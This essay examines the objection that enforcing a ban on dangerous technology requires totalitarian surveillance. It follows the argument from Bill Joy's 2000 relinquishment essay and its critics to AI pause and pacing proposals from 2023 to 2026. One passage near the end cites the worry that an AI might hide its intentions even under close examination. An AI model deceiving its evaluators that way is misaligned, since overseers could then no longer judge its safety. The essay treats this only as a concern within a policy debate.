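# The Totalitarianism Objection to Halting Technology: From the 2000 Relinquishment Debate to AI Pause Proposals

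## What Joy asked for in 2000 and what AI pause proposals ask for

According to the totalitarianism objection, a ban on a dangerous technology works only if someone can catch the people who break it. Where almost anyone could break it, the argument goes, catching them requires watching almost everyone, and a state that can do that is totalitarian or soon will be. Critics raised this objection against the computer scientist Bill Joy in 2000 and 2001, after he proposed giving up dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Since 2023, people who want companies or governments to stop training more powerful artificial intelligence (AI) have faced a similar objection.

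The objection concerns enforcement, so how strongly it applies to a proposal depends largely on what the ban would cover, who would impose it, how long it would last and how anyone would verify compliance. Joy and the AI campaigners answered these questions quite differently, and Joy left some of them open.

### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy was an unlikely person to call for limits on technology. He had worked on the Berkeley version of Unix, co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems and was still its chief scientist. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) traced his unease to a conference in the autumn of 1998. There he heard Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of the first reading machine for the blind, predict that humans would become robots or fuse with them. Joy had always regarded such predictions as science fiction, but he found them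 much harder to dismiss from someone whose record he respected.

Joy worried mainly about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR, with robotics including machine intelligence). He thought they differed from earlier dangerous technologies because their products could copy themselves. A single replicating machine or organism can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy had spent 25 years working on computer networks, where runaway copying is a familiar problem that at worst disables a machine or a service. He expected it to do far more damage in the physical world.

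Joy feared a different disaster from each field. In genetics, he feared that someone would deliberately make a plague, as a vengeful biologist does in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*. In nanotechnology, he feared "gray goo", the engineer Eric Drexler's scenario in which tiny replicators spread like pollen and reduce living nature to dust within days. Joy thought a simple laboratory accident could set it off. The danger from robotics was the furthest off. He expected the computers of 2030 to be about a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which might be enough for an intelligent robot. From there, he saw only a small step to a species of robots that makes evolved copies of itself.

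Joy was just as troubled by who could do these things. Nuclear weapons had required, at least for a time, rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale activity. He wrote that GNR would put comparable destruction within reach of individuals and small groups, without large facilities or rare materials: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He called this knowledge-enabled mass destruction.

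Before proposing a ban, Joy considered the alternatives. Leaving Earth would mean abandoning most people, and the same dangers might follow those who left. He spent longer on defensive shields. He recalled the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles, and the writer Arthur C. Clarke's verdict that a complete national shield was nonsense. Drexler had suggested a nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere that would find and destroy stray replicators. Joy answered that nothing could stop such a system from developing an autoimmune disease and attacking the biosphere itself. He concluded that genetics and robotics were also too powerful to shield against in the time available, and that developing the shields would be at least as dangerous as the original threat. This is one of the essay's less developed arguments, because the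 autoimmune objection concerns one particular scheme and Joy extended it to the other two fields in a couple of sentences, without an example from either.

Having ruled out escape and defence, Joy saw one realistic option left, which he called relinquishment. It meant holding back any technology whose risks are too great "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He wanted to restrict some research as well as some products, because ideas can be copied freely and, unlike uranium, don't have to be mined.

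It is hard to say how much research Joy wanted to give up. He wrote of relinquishing "certain" GNR technologies but never listed them, so his proposal can be read as narrow or sweeping. He did not want to close down whole sciences, and he thought that golden rice, a crop with built-in vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its makers took proper care. He wrote that if humanity could agree on what it wanted and where it was heading, it might then understand what it could and should give up.

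Joy saw a hopeful precedent in the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons, unilaterally and without preconditions. By his account, the government realized that such weapons take enormous effort to invent but are easy to copy, so further work would only arm rogue states and terrorists. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 followed. Joy hoped that abolishing nuclear weapons could build on these treaties and help to form "a habit of relinquishing dangerous technologies".

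### How Joy proposed to check it

Joy discussed verification in five paragraphs near the end of a long essay, and later critics had the most to say about this part. He began by saying that verification would be "a difficult problem, but not an unsolvable one", and that diplomats had already done much of the groundwork through their work on weapons treaties. The new task, he wrote, was to apply that work to technologies "naturally much more commercial than military".

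He then explained why this would be harder than controlling nuclear technology. He argued that the difficulty of verification grows in proportion to the difficulty of telling forbidden activity from legitimate activity. In 1945 this was fairly easy, because nuclear technology split reasonably well into civilian and military uses, atomic tests were hard to hide, and instruments could detect radioactivity. Governments could also keep weapons research inside national laboratories. GNR offered none of these advantages. Companies were pursuing it everywhere for profit, and the same work could be used to treat people or to kill them.

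Joy concluded from this that enforcement would need a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, "but on an unprecedented scale", and this conclusion made his proposal notorious. The regime would have to cover cyberspace as well as physical facilities. Joy acknowledged that verification would inevitably conflict with individual privacy and with companies' wish to keep their information to themselves, and he predicted "strong resistance to this loss of privacy and freedom of action". He had a partial remedy in mind for companies, presumably some new form of intellectual property protection that would make openness bearable, but he suggested nothing comparable for individuals.

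The last element was personal conscience. Scientists and engineers would adopt a strong ethical code resembling the Hippocratic oath, and they would need the courage to blow the whistle, even if doing so harmed them badly. Joy linked this to a call by Hans Bethe, a Manhattan Project physicist, for all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction.

In the passage, Joy named no inspectorate, no penalties and no way of dealing with a country that refused to join. He wanted a much larger version of the inspection system for chemical and biological weapons, but the biological part did not yet exist. In 2000 the chemical weapons treaty had inspectors, while governments were still negotiating over whether to add them to the biological weapons treaty.

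### What an AI pause would count

People who want to halt AI usually propose limits on the amount of arithmetic used to make a system, a measure that plays no part in Joy's plan. A modern AI model, such as the GPT-4 language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, contains a vast collection of adjustable numbers. Computers set these numbers during a training run, often over months, by repeatedly running the model on huge amounts of text, measuring how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusting the numbers so that it does slightly better.

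Every nudge takes additions and multiplications, and the size of a training run is the total number of these operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations). "Compute" means the capacity to carry them out, and by extension the specialised chips that provide it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a group that wants an international ban on superhuman AI. According to its *Summary* (2026) of a draft AI treaty, GPT-4 was the first model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. The H100, a widely used AI chip from the American firm Nvidia, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in ordinary training. A single H100 would need about three centuries for a run of that size, so developers use thousands of chips at once.

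A pause, or moratorium, is a halt to training above some level. It can last for a set time or be indefinite.

### The two proposals of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, made the word "pause" famous. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include everyone working at that level. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. Two days later Akhil (2023), in *Pause Giant AI Experiments!*, the institute's newsletter, put the figure above 30,000.

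The request was narrow. It left existing products and most AI research alone, and the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) stressed that it concerned "a very small pool of actors". Asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the institute replied that most researchers consider total training computation a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold, though the institute did not give a number.

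The signatories also did not explain how anyone would verify the halt. They wanted regulators to track large pools of computing capability, but only as one of the measures to put in place before laboratories trained larger models. The pause itself would have relied mostly on the companies' word. The institute's precedent fits this reading. Joy had looked to disarmament treaties between states, while the institute pointed to the Asilomar conference of 1975. Before that conference, scientists had themselves halted experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA that combines genetic material from different sources) until they could agree on safety rules.

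The companies did not stop. By 2025, on an estimate that MIRI cites, about thirty models had passed 10²⁵ operations.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of MIRI, thought the letter was better than nothing but declined to sign it. In a *TIME* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) objected that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He expected a superhuman AI built with current methods to kill everyone, which would leave engineers no second attempt. He thought that solving the safety problem could easily take thirty years, so a six-month pause would not help much.

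He therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He considered one exemption, for systems trained only on biology problems and not on internet text, but said he would drop it if it complicated matters. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used for training, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone may use to train a system, and lower the cap over the years as training methods became more efficient.

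Yudkowsky's enforcement clause drew the most attention. He wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Joy had written nothing similar. But his inspectors would have had to monitor research itself, wherever people did it, while Yudkowsky wanted governments to monitor chips and the buildings that house them.

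### Proposals of 2025 and 2026

Later proposals differ widely in length, threshold and enforcement. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement sets no threshold and doesn't say how the ban would be enforced. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, proposes a halt that could last decades and would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Enforcement would rely on chip tracking and inspection, backed by sanctions and, as a last resort, force. The limit is less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4, so the treaty would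 forbid new training runs that the 2023 letter would have allowed. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a milder measure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which would let training continue but cap the share of a company's compute used to make models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They see that year as time to set up something more durable, such as the MIRI treaty or Plan A, an international scheme from their own group, the AI Futures Project.

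"Pacing" became the common word for such milder measures during 2026. In July, employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). On 12 September, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with the access of an employee, then limits that companies in democracies agree among themselves, and finally, as far as possible, coordination with authoritarian governments. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals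 found rare agreement on safety*, report that he considers a full international pause the hardest of these agreements to reach.

The unit of measurement for a limit is no longer settled. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on "pretraining loss", a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

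| Proposal | What stops | For how long | Who imposes it | How anyone checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joy, 2000 | GNR work that is too dangerous, including some research; no list | No end date | Unspecified; weapons treaties are the model | Verification as for biological weapons on a far larger scale, at sites and in cyberspace; ethical oath; whistleblowers |
| Future of Life Institute, open letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The laboratories, or governments if they refuse | "Verifiable", but no method |
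| Yudkowsky, 2023 | All large training runs | Indefinitely | Governments, by multinational agreement | Tracking of all GPU sales; intelligence on foreign clusters; airstrikes on rogue data centres |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | New training above 10²⁴ operations; some AI research | Potentially decades | A coalition under US and Chinese leadership | Chip tracking, inspectors, whistleblowers |
| Amodei, 2026 | Nothing outright; capabilities grow more slowly | No fixed term | Companies first, then democratic governments, then others if possible | Outside evaluators inside each company |

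## The totalitarianism objection in 2000 and 2001

An early version of the objection predates Joy's essay and appears in a book he discussed, Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler imagined that one country or alliance would be the first to build assemblers, machines that build things atom by atom and can copy themselves. He thought the leader could gain time by sharing only safe, limited assemblers and destroying the records of how it had made the first ones, but that someone would eventually repeat the work. Preventing that indefinitely would take "detailed, universal policing on a totalitarian scale", and Drexler considered this cure about as dangerous as the disease if anything like a modern government administered it. Two paragraphs later, he proposed an immune system. Joy's essay answered that proposal but not the remark about policing.

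In that passage Drexler was asking how to keep latecomers from catching up with a leader who already had the technology. His next chapter comes closer to Joy's problem. He went through four ways of stopping research in nanotechnology and AI and expected all of them to fail. If some researchers refused to take part, others would carry on, and if the democracies banned the work at home, a more repressive state would take the lead. A worldwide treaty looked more promising, but biochemistry leads to nanotechnology, and ordinary computing to AI, in small, profitable steps, so negotiators would find no natural place to stop. Inspectors also couldn't find a microscopic replicator, or a program written by "some hacker in a basement", the way they can find a reactor. The last option was conquest, which meant occupying nuclear-armed countries and then trusting the conqueror to watch the whole world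 forever without developing the technology itself.

Drexler thought opposition could be useful as "selective, intelligently targeted delay" until defences were ready. But most of what Joy's critics said about a halt had already been in print for fourteen years.

### The charge against Joy

The first worries about civil liberties came within days of the essay. On 15 March 2000 the software engineer Peter Trei alerted a mailing list on politics and technology in a post titled *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research* (2000), urging subscribers to take the essay seriously because Joy was no crank. *Bill Joy Killjoy* (2000), published in April on the religion website Beliefnet, described what a working ban might involve: tight regulation of biotech and nanotech equipment, surprise searches of suspected bootleggers, and intensive monitoring of the web to see who was learning about what.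 It said that such measures could work in principle, but only worldwide, and that they might bring massive intrusions on privacy and the danger of a police state.

In May, Max More (2000) set out his objections more systematically in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. More was a philosopher and the president of Extropy Institute, a transhumanist group whose members wanted to use technology to overcome human biological limits. He called relinquishment unworkable, because six billion people would never agree to it, and unethical, because it would prolong illness, hunger and ageing for people whom the technologies could help. His third objection was that in practice relinquishment would produce authoritarian control and still fail, but he left this for a separate response, which does not seem to have appeared. The essay touches on it only in a few asides, which do not explain why enforcement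 would have to be authoritarian. More wrote that coercive enforcement would turn Joy's "utopian fantasy" into a "frightening dystopia", and he placed Joy in a line of autocrats who had burned books and put science under state control.

*Wired* printed about ten pages of letters in July. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), by a disappointed technology enthusiast, counted 85 correspondents and found most of them broadly favourable to Joy. The totalitarianism charge was therefore a minority view even among *Wired* readers, but it had prominent advocates. In Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000), Gregory Stock, who directed a programme on medicine and technology at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that people would never agree to forgo these technologies unless a disaster happened first, and that the only feasible way to delay them seriously would be "to impose an intrusive totalitarian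 solution globally". John Gilmore, a cofounder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, thought that governments could build a worldwide police state to hunt down people who investigated the forbidden subjects, and that it would work about as well as the drug war.

These critics agree on the danger but give different reasons for expecting it. Some point to the number of people who could break a ban, others to the technologies it would have to cover, the countries that would refuse to join, or the character of its enforcers. A proposal can avoid one of these objections and still face the others.

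### The reach argument

Virginia Postrel, editor-at-large of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, made the most detailed early case. In *Joy, to the World* (June 2000), she called Joy's prescriptions "breathtakingly naive, blinkered, and totalitarian". Postrel began with Joy's statement that the new technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials. She argued that a government trying to control atomic physics in the 1930s would have had to deal with a few dozen world-class physicists, while Joy's inspectors would face six billion potential developers and have to watch every garage, basement, bathroom and mountain hideaway on the planet. She doubted that anyone could do this, since the American authorities had failed to find one suspected bomber in the hills of North Carolina, let alone destroy every cocaine facility in Central America.

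The technology writer George Gilder and Richard Vigilante made a similar argument nine months later, in the March 2001 issue of *The American Spectator*, a conservative magazine. If a catastrophe requires only a computer and common materials, they argued, then every business is a suspect, and the authorities must restrain people before anyone has committed an offence.

The objection depends heavily on this point about timing. Ordinary criminal law mostly leaves people alone until there is some sign they have done wrong, and relies on the threat of punishment to deter others. That is a poor defence against a plague or a self-copying machine, since one offence may be enough to cause disaster and a trial would come too late. To prevent that offence, the police would need to investigate people they have no reason to suspect.

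In full, the reach argument runs as follows:

1. Dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics needs only knowledge, a computer and common materials. *(Weakest premise.)*
2. Almost anyone could therefore do it, at home or in an ordinary business.
3. A single violation could be catastrophic, so the authorities must prevent violations and cannot rely on punishing them.
4. To prevent something that almost anyone could do in private, the authorities must watch almost everyone.
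5. A state that watches almost everyone is totalitarian or soon will be.
6. Therefore, enforcing a ban on this work takes a totalitarian state.

The argument is strong against Joy himself, since he had said that knowledge and common materials would be enough to create the danger. The easier it was to create, the more people his inspectors would have to watch.

The claim rests on a forecast. In 2000 no laboratory could build a replicating nanomachine, so nobody knew what building one in a garage would require. Even people who expected the technologies to become cheap sometimes predicted that access would be less than universal. The historian George Dyson, in his letter to Wired, predicted that creating a designer organism would soon take little more than a few credit cards and accounts with suppliers. But suppliers keep records and can turn customers away. If a dangerous project has to go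 through them, a government can inspect a limited number of firms instead of searching people's basements.

The last step, from surveillance to totalitarianism, is also less certain than it sounds. One can imagine a state that inspects every basement for replicators and otherwise lets people vote, publish and trade as they like. Perhaps no such state would stay within those limits for long, but that depends on how governments behave once they have the power to search everyone. Counting potential offenders, as the reach argument does, cannot establish this, so the reach argument depends on the abuse-of-power argument for its last step.

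Critics who shared Joy's view of the danger face a further difficulty. If almost anyone will soon be able to cause a catastrophe with ordinary equipment, even a government that allows the research will have to find the few people who intend to misuse it.

### The inseparability argument

Kurzweil shared Joy's view of the danger. In *Promise and Peril*, an article from October, Kurzweil (2000) recalled that he often ended up defending Joy's forecasts against sceptics in public debates. He objected that Joy wanted to give up fields that nobody can separate from the rest of technology. He argued that nanotechnology is the inevitable result of a general trend towards smaller devices, and that a great many projects with different goals are pursuing it, so there is no central programme to cancel.

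Kurzweil quoted Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed people with mail bombs in a campaign against industrial society, and named him only after the quotation. Kaczynski argued that modern technology is a unified system, so people can't remove the bad parts and keep only the good ones. Medicine, for example, depends on progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computer science. Kurzweil agreed that the benefits and risks are deeply entangled, but thought Kaczynski was wrong about which is greater.

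In this article, he called abandoning whole fields untenable and said that giving up technological progress would be economic suicide and a betrayal of people with cancer and other diseases, but he did not accuse Joy of totalitarianism. He raised totalitarianism in 2001, in his reply to Gilder and Vigilante, where he argued that avoiding the dangerous technologies would mean giving up nearly all technology, and that only "a totalitarian system" could bring that about. He conceded that Joy's proposal did not go that far.

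It is an important concession. Kurzweil no longer needs to say that Joy asked for tyranny, or even for a very broad ban. He needs to show that a limited ban would have to keep growing:

1. Dangerous and useful work depend on the same knowledge, tools and skills.
2. A ban on the dangerous work will fail as long as people may keep those shared tools and skills. *(Weakest premise.)*
3. To be effective, the ban must therefore spread to whatever the two kinds of work have in common, which in the end is nearly all technology.
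4. People will not give up nearly all technology voluntarily.
5. Only a totalitarian system could make them.
6. Therefore, an effective ban on the dangerous work leads to a totalitarian system.

Joy had already conceded much of the objection's premise when he wrote that the technologies do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses. Postrel gave reasons to expect resistance. She expected China and India to invest heavily in nanotechnology for the material plenty it promised, and thought rich eccentrics would always be willing to pay for research that might keep them alive or cure someone they loved.

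But a ban on one technology need not cover the tools it shares with others. Governments prohibit chemical weapons without prohibiting chemistry, although both use the same training and much of the same equipment. Kurzweil's own recommendation is also a problem for the argument. He wanted nanotechnologists to renounce machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment while the rest of the field continued, which he called fine-grained relinquishment. If that is feasible, at least one prohibition can hold without spreading to the rest of the field.

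A defender could still cite Drexler's observation about small steps. Where no natural boundary exists, any limit is somewhat arbitrary, and the next step beyond it always looks harmless and profitable. This is a reason to expect constant pressure on the limit, but a weaker reason to expect it to fail, since governments regularly enforce arbitrary limits such as speed limits. They can do this when they can measure what people are doing, and Joy had not said what his inspectors would measure.

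### The world-government argument

Several critics thought relinquishment would cause its worst problems between countries rather than within one. Beliefnet argued that limiting only American research would mainly drive American scientists abroad. Max More compared unilateral relinquishment to unilateral disarmament, and feared that it would leave powerful abilities with people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". Drexler had gone further. He saw some sense in giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally, because an enemy can use them to destroy a country but not to govern it. But he expected that an aggressive state with advanced nanotechnology and AI could seize and rule even a nation of committed resisters.

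The argument for a world government then goes like this:

1. A single country that continues the work can defeat a ban that all the others observe.
2. The work promises wealth, health and military power, so at least one capable country will refuse to join or will cheat.
3. Only an authority above all countries can make that country comply. *(Weakest premise.)*
4. An authority that can make every country comply is a world government.
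5. Therefore, an effective ban needs a world government.

This conclusion does not yet imply tyranny, because a world government might be mild and have a single task. Stock and Gilmore inferred a global police state by adding the reach argument that if the forbidden work can happen in any basement, the world authority must look into basements everywhere.

The claim that only a higher authority will do leaves out the treaties, bargains, sanctions and threats that states constantly use on one another, with mixed results. Joy had offered the Acheson–Lilienthal report as a precedent. The report, which Robert Oppenheimer helped to write after the Second World War, proposed that nations hand nuclear weapons work over to an international agency. Joy quoted the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought that this would have prevented a secret arms race "without resorting to armed world government". But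 the United Nations never adopted the version put before it in 1946, and Rhodes believed that Stalin would almost certainly have rejected it anyway. Joy listed "distrust by the Soviets" among the obstacles, to which Postrel responded, "Poor Stalin". She was mocking Joy's hope that every country would join, and the history supports her on that point.

### The abuse-of-power argument

Even if every country accepted a ban and it worked, someone would have to enforce it. Drexler doubted that a power strong enough to conquer the world could be trusted to suppress its own research. The novelist Vernor Vinge made a similar point in Wired, writing that relinquishment is probably bad when it requires "nonrelinquished enforcement". He presumably meant bans whose enforcers keep the forbidden technology to find it elsewhere. For example, if it takes nanomachines to detect nanomachines, a ban on nanotechnology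 would leave the enforcer as the only organisation that has it.

Others worried about more ordinary kinds of abuse. Trei told *Wired* that Joy's article was "manna from heaven" for people who wanted tighter central control, and he expected opponents of privacy and anonymity to cite it. The enthusiast who counted the *Wired* letters foresaw a political scramble in which every group that hoped to coerce others would present its demands as a further case of relinquishment. The fear is that once a list of forbidden technologies exists, people will add items that have nothing to do with human extinction.

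Put together, the argument has this form:

1. The enforcers of a ban need exceptional powers to search, monitor and punish, and perhaps exclusive use of the technology itself.
2. The danger has no end date, so they will hold these powers indefinitely.
3. Nobody else will be in a position to restrain or remove them. *(Weakest premise.)*
4. People who hold such powers without restraint eventually abuse them.
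5. Therefore, enforcing the ban creates a danger that may be as bad as the one it prevents.

Whether anyone can restrain the enforcers depends on how enforcement is set up. Courts, elections, rival agencies and foreign inspectors restrain police forces much more in some countries than in others. Drexler allowed for this by limiting his warning to policing by something like a modern government. Joy was easy to attack because he didn't describe any institution, which left his critics free to imagine the worst one.

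The comparison in the conclusion is harder to assess, and nobody in this debate tried very hard to make it. Joy feared extinction, which is permanent, whereas tyrannies have fallen. But the tyrannies that fell usually had rivals abroad, and a worldwide one would have none. More did take a position on the broader question of safety versus freedom. He wrote that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it would not necessarily be the most ethical choice for people who value the free pursuit of knowledge and progress. A reader who puts survival first can accept everything More says about authoritarian control and still prefer the ban.

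### The claim that bans drive work underground

Critics regularly made a practical objection alongside the political one. Kurzweil argued that abandoning broad areas of technology would push them underground, where neither ethics nor regulation would slow development and "less stable, less responsible practitioners" would end up with all the deadly expertise. He repeated this in his *Wired* letter and in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange with the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos. Gilmore agreed, and added that everyone else would be unprepared when a secret laboratory made a breakthrough and used it in business or war. Trevor Goldstein, a research analyst, also writing in *Wired*, concluded that it would be better to continue the research and develop countermeasures along the way.

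The claim is that some people will disobey, which is surely true of any ban, and that they will do as well in hiding as in the open, which is much more doubtful. Secret researchers have trouble recruiting staff, buying equipment, raising money and learning from colleagues. Kurzweil himself described progress as a multitude of projects feeding into one another, which suggests that a few isolated groups would fall far behind. A ban could therefore slow the work considerably even if it didn't stop it. The risk that Gilmore described would remain, though, because the ban would also slow the defenders, possibly by more.

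The most striking historical example offered at the time illustrates the risk of a ban in one country, for which there are better arguments, and is little evidence about secret laboratories. A critic whose article circulated on a mailing list in June 2000, under the heading *Article critiquing Bill Joy* (2000), recalled that Britain had banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and argued that as a result German missiles bombarded London instead of the other way round. In this example, research moved abroad, in the open, to a rival state. The ban also applied only to private experimenters, so the British government was still free to build rockets, and nearly seventy years passed between the law and the missiles.

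The claim that bans drive research underground also seems to conflict with the charge of totalitarianism, since the first implies that enforcement will be too weak and the second that it will be too strong. The usual way to reconcile them is to say that any enforcement strong enough to work would be intolerable. Several critics were more pessimistic and expected repression and failure together. They included More, Gilmore and the critic with the rocket example, who thought that Joy's bans would need "a global police state even to fail plausibly".

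If even a police state could not enforce the ban, then it is wrong to say that the ban works only under totalitarianism, because it does not work at all. The objection then becomes a prediction that governments will respond to each failure of the ban with more surveillance. The drug war is a fair example of governments persisting with a failing policy. But democracies have persisted with it for decades without becoming totalitarian, which is a problem for anyone who uses it to show that a technology ban must lead to totalitarianism.

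### Critics who left the charge out

Some of the best-known replies to Joy barely mentioned tyranny. Dertouzos, who ran MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, objected that nobody can tell in advance which technologies to give up. In extracts in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he asked whether cars have been good or bad for society on balance. He argued that if people cannot settle that with decades of hindsight, they cannot judge inventions that do not exist yet. He also doubted that faster chips would lead to smarter machines, let alone self-copying ones.

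This would count against Joy's proposal even if enforcing it were cheap and harmless. Dertouzos was also not especially worried about surveillance. In his exchange with Kurzweil, he accepted computer-assisted surveillance, ethical guidelines, and regulation as partial remedies for the harmful uses of technology.

Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, thought Joy had tunnel vision because he extended a technology's path into the future and left out everything that might change it. They compared him to R. M. Langer, a physicist who predicted in 1940 that households would soon run on their own uranium. Langer had treated the remaining difficulties as details and had not considered cost, regulation or public protest. Their more recent example was genetically modified food, which had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s. Within a few years, European campaigners had put legal and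 political obstacles in its way, protesters in India had attacked seed companies, and farmers were pulling up crops they feared they couldn't sell.

Brown and Duguid answered the reach argument without setting out to. They described a technology that met serious resistance although no one was watching every farm and laboratory. They also pointed out that biotechnology laboratories compete and collaborate so closely that people constantly watch one another's work, which limits what anyone can do unnoticed. This is a kind of surveillance, but colleagues and rivals carry it out without direction from a state. Consumers can ruin a product that needs buyers, and colleagues can notice a strange experiment, but neither will stop a capable loner who wants to release a plague, the person Joy feared most.

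Brown and Duguid mentioned civil liberties once, and they traced the danger to a different source than Joy's other critics did. They recalled that Thomas Malthus had wrongly predicted that population would far outrun the food supply, and that his forecast had provided a rationale for Britain's repressive Poor Laws in the nineteenth century. They warned that overestimating the threat from new technologies could likewise create a climate in which civil liberties look like "an expendable luxury". On this view, a society can start to lose its freedoms before it bans any technology, simply because enough people believe the forecasts, so the warning applies as much to Kurzweil, who believed most of them, as to Joy.

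## The same objection against AI moratoria since 2023

Critics revived the charge of totalitarianism within months of the March 2023 proposals. This time, many of them moved in the same circles as the campaigners for a pause and knew the arguments about AI risk well, and some worked on AI safety themselves.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, gave the fullest version of the objection in September 2023, in an essay on the possibility of an indefinite AI pause. He wrote it for a debate on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Barnett argued that governments may well extend a temporary ban, and that countries gain by breaking it. Training also gets cheaper every year, so more and more people could break the ban. Much of the drop in cost comes from better methods, and stopping those would mean policing research.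 He concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a worldwide police state.

### How a temporary pause might become an indefinite one

Barnett was writing about an indefinite pause on advanced AI. He was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm, and left that question to others. He defined advanced AI as systems that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour. He defined an indefinite pause as legal restrictions, with no predictable end date, that delay the spread of such systems by over ten years compared with a free market. In 2023 he put the chance of such a pause at between 10% and 50%.

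This definition is milder than the word "indefinite" suggests, since a twelve-year delay caused by slow licensing would meet it. The 10 to 50% is therefore not the probability of a police state, which Barnett did not estimate.

Barnett sorted past moratoria into two groups. Scientists and governments soon lifted some of them, including the 1974 halt to recombinant DNA experiments and a 2014 halt to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Others became law. The 1958 halt to nuclear tests above ground led to a treaty in 1963, and many countries have banned human cloning with no plan to lift the ban. Germany suspended nuclear power for a planned three months after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out. A technology can also stall without a ban. Nuclear plants are legal to build in the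 United States, but capacity has barely grown since 1990, which he blamed partly on regulators who kept tightening the rules.

These cases show that a short pause can turn into a long one, but not that it usually does. The first group includes the precedent that the Future of Life Institute chose for its open letter. The test moratorium is also better evidence that countries defect than that bans last, because the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, two years before the treaty, and the United States followed.

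Barnett had a stronger argument about how an AI pause would end. If governments kept the pause until a company could prove its system safe, he doubted that anyone could do so within decades, because one of the main fears is that an AI will hide its intentions even under close examination. Ending the pause would also become more dangerous the longer it lasted. Chips would keep improving while nobody could use them for large training runs, so lifting the ban would release years of progress at once. Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher in the same debate, calculated that if chip performance per dollar keeps doubling every two and a half years, it will be 16 times higher after ten years and 256 times higher after twenty. A government that foresaw such a jump might prefer to extend the pause.

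Campaigners asked for more after 2023. In its 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute replaced the six-month pause with a ban on superintelligence that would last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Barnett's worry about proof applies directly to this condition, although scientists can reach a consensus without a proof. In 2026, however, the leading laboratories moved the discussion towards pacing, which need not stop any training.

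Some people who want a pause worry that it would be too short. *AI pause the case for ASAP* disputes the view that campaigners have limited "pausing credit", perhaps enough for a few months, and should save it until AI is more dangerous. If that view is right, a pause is more likely to end too early than to last for ever.

### Why a long pause might need a police state

Barnett compared countries that refused to join an AI pause to tax havens. Governments have a strong interest in keeping taxes on capital from falling too low, but they have failed to eliminate tax havens because any country that sets a low rate attracts money from the others. AI that can replace human workers offers a far larger reward. He thought that a country that broke the pause might be richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Preventing this for long would probably take a world government, and perhaps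 a war against countries that did not want one. Drexler made much the same argument in 1986. Both arguments hold only if states cannot make one another comply by milder means.

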